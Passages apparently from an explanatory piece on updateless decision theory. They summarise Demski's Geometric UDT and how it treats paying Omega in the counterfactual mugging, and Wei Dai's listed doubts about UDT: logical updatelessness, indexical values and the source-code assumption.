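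In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski turns the idea into a general proposal. He divides the prior into hypotheses, measures the gain under each one relative to an updateful policy, and chooses the policy that maximises the product of these gains. Whether such an agent pays Omega seems to depend on how she divides her prior. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying can only lose money under tails, so she refuses. If a single hypothesis includes both Omega and a fair coin, paying has an expected gain of $4,950 under that hypothesis, so she pays. The agent has to decide what counts as one hypothesis instead of which facts to ignore.

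Dai himself has become less confident in UDT. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that he is "really not sure" whether it is on the right track, and lists problems that he thinks nobody has definitively solved. One is how to make the most obvious form of updatelessness about logic work. Another is that UDT assumes agents don't have indexical values, which depend on who and where one is, though people do seem to have them. Someone who has seen tails may care about her own $100 in a way she doesn't care about the $10,000 she would have had on heads, and UDT doesn't allow for that preference. Dai also points out that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code and so reason about how its choices match those of others, which people can't do.
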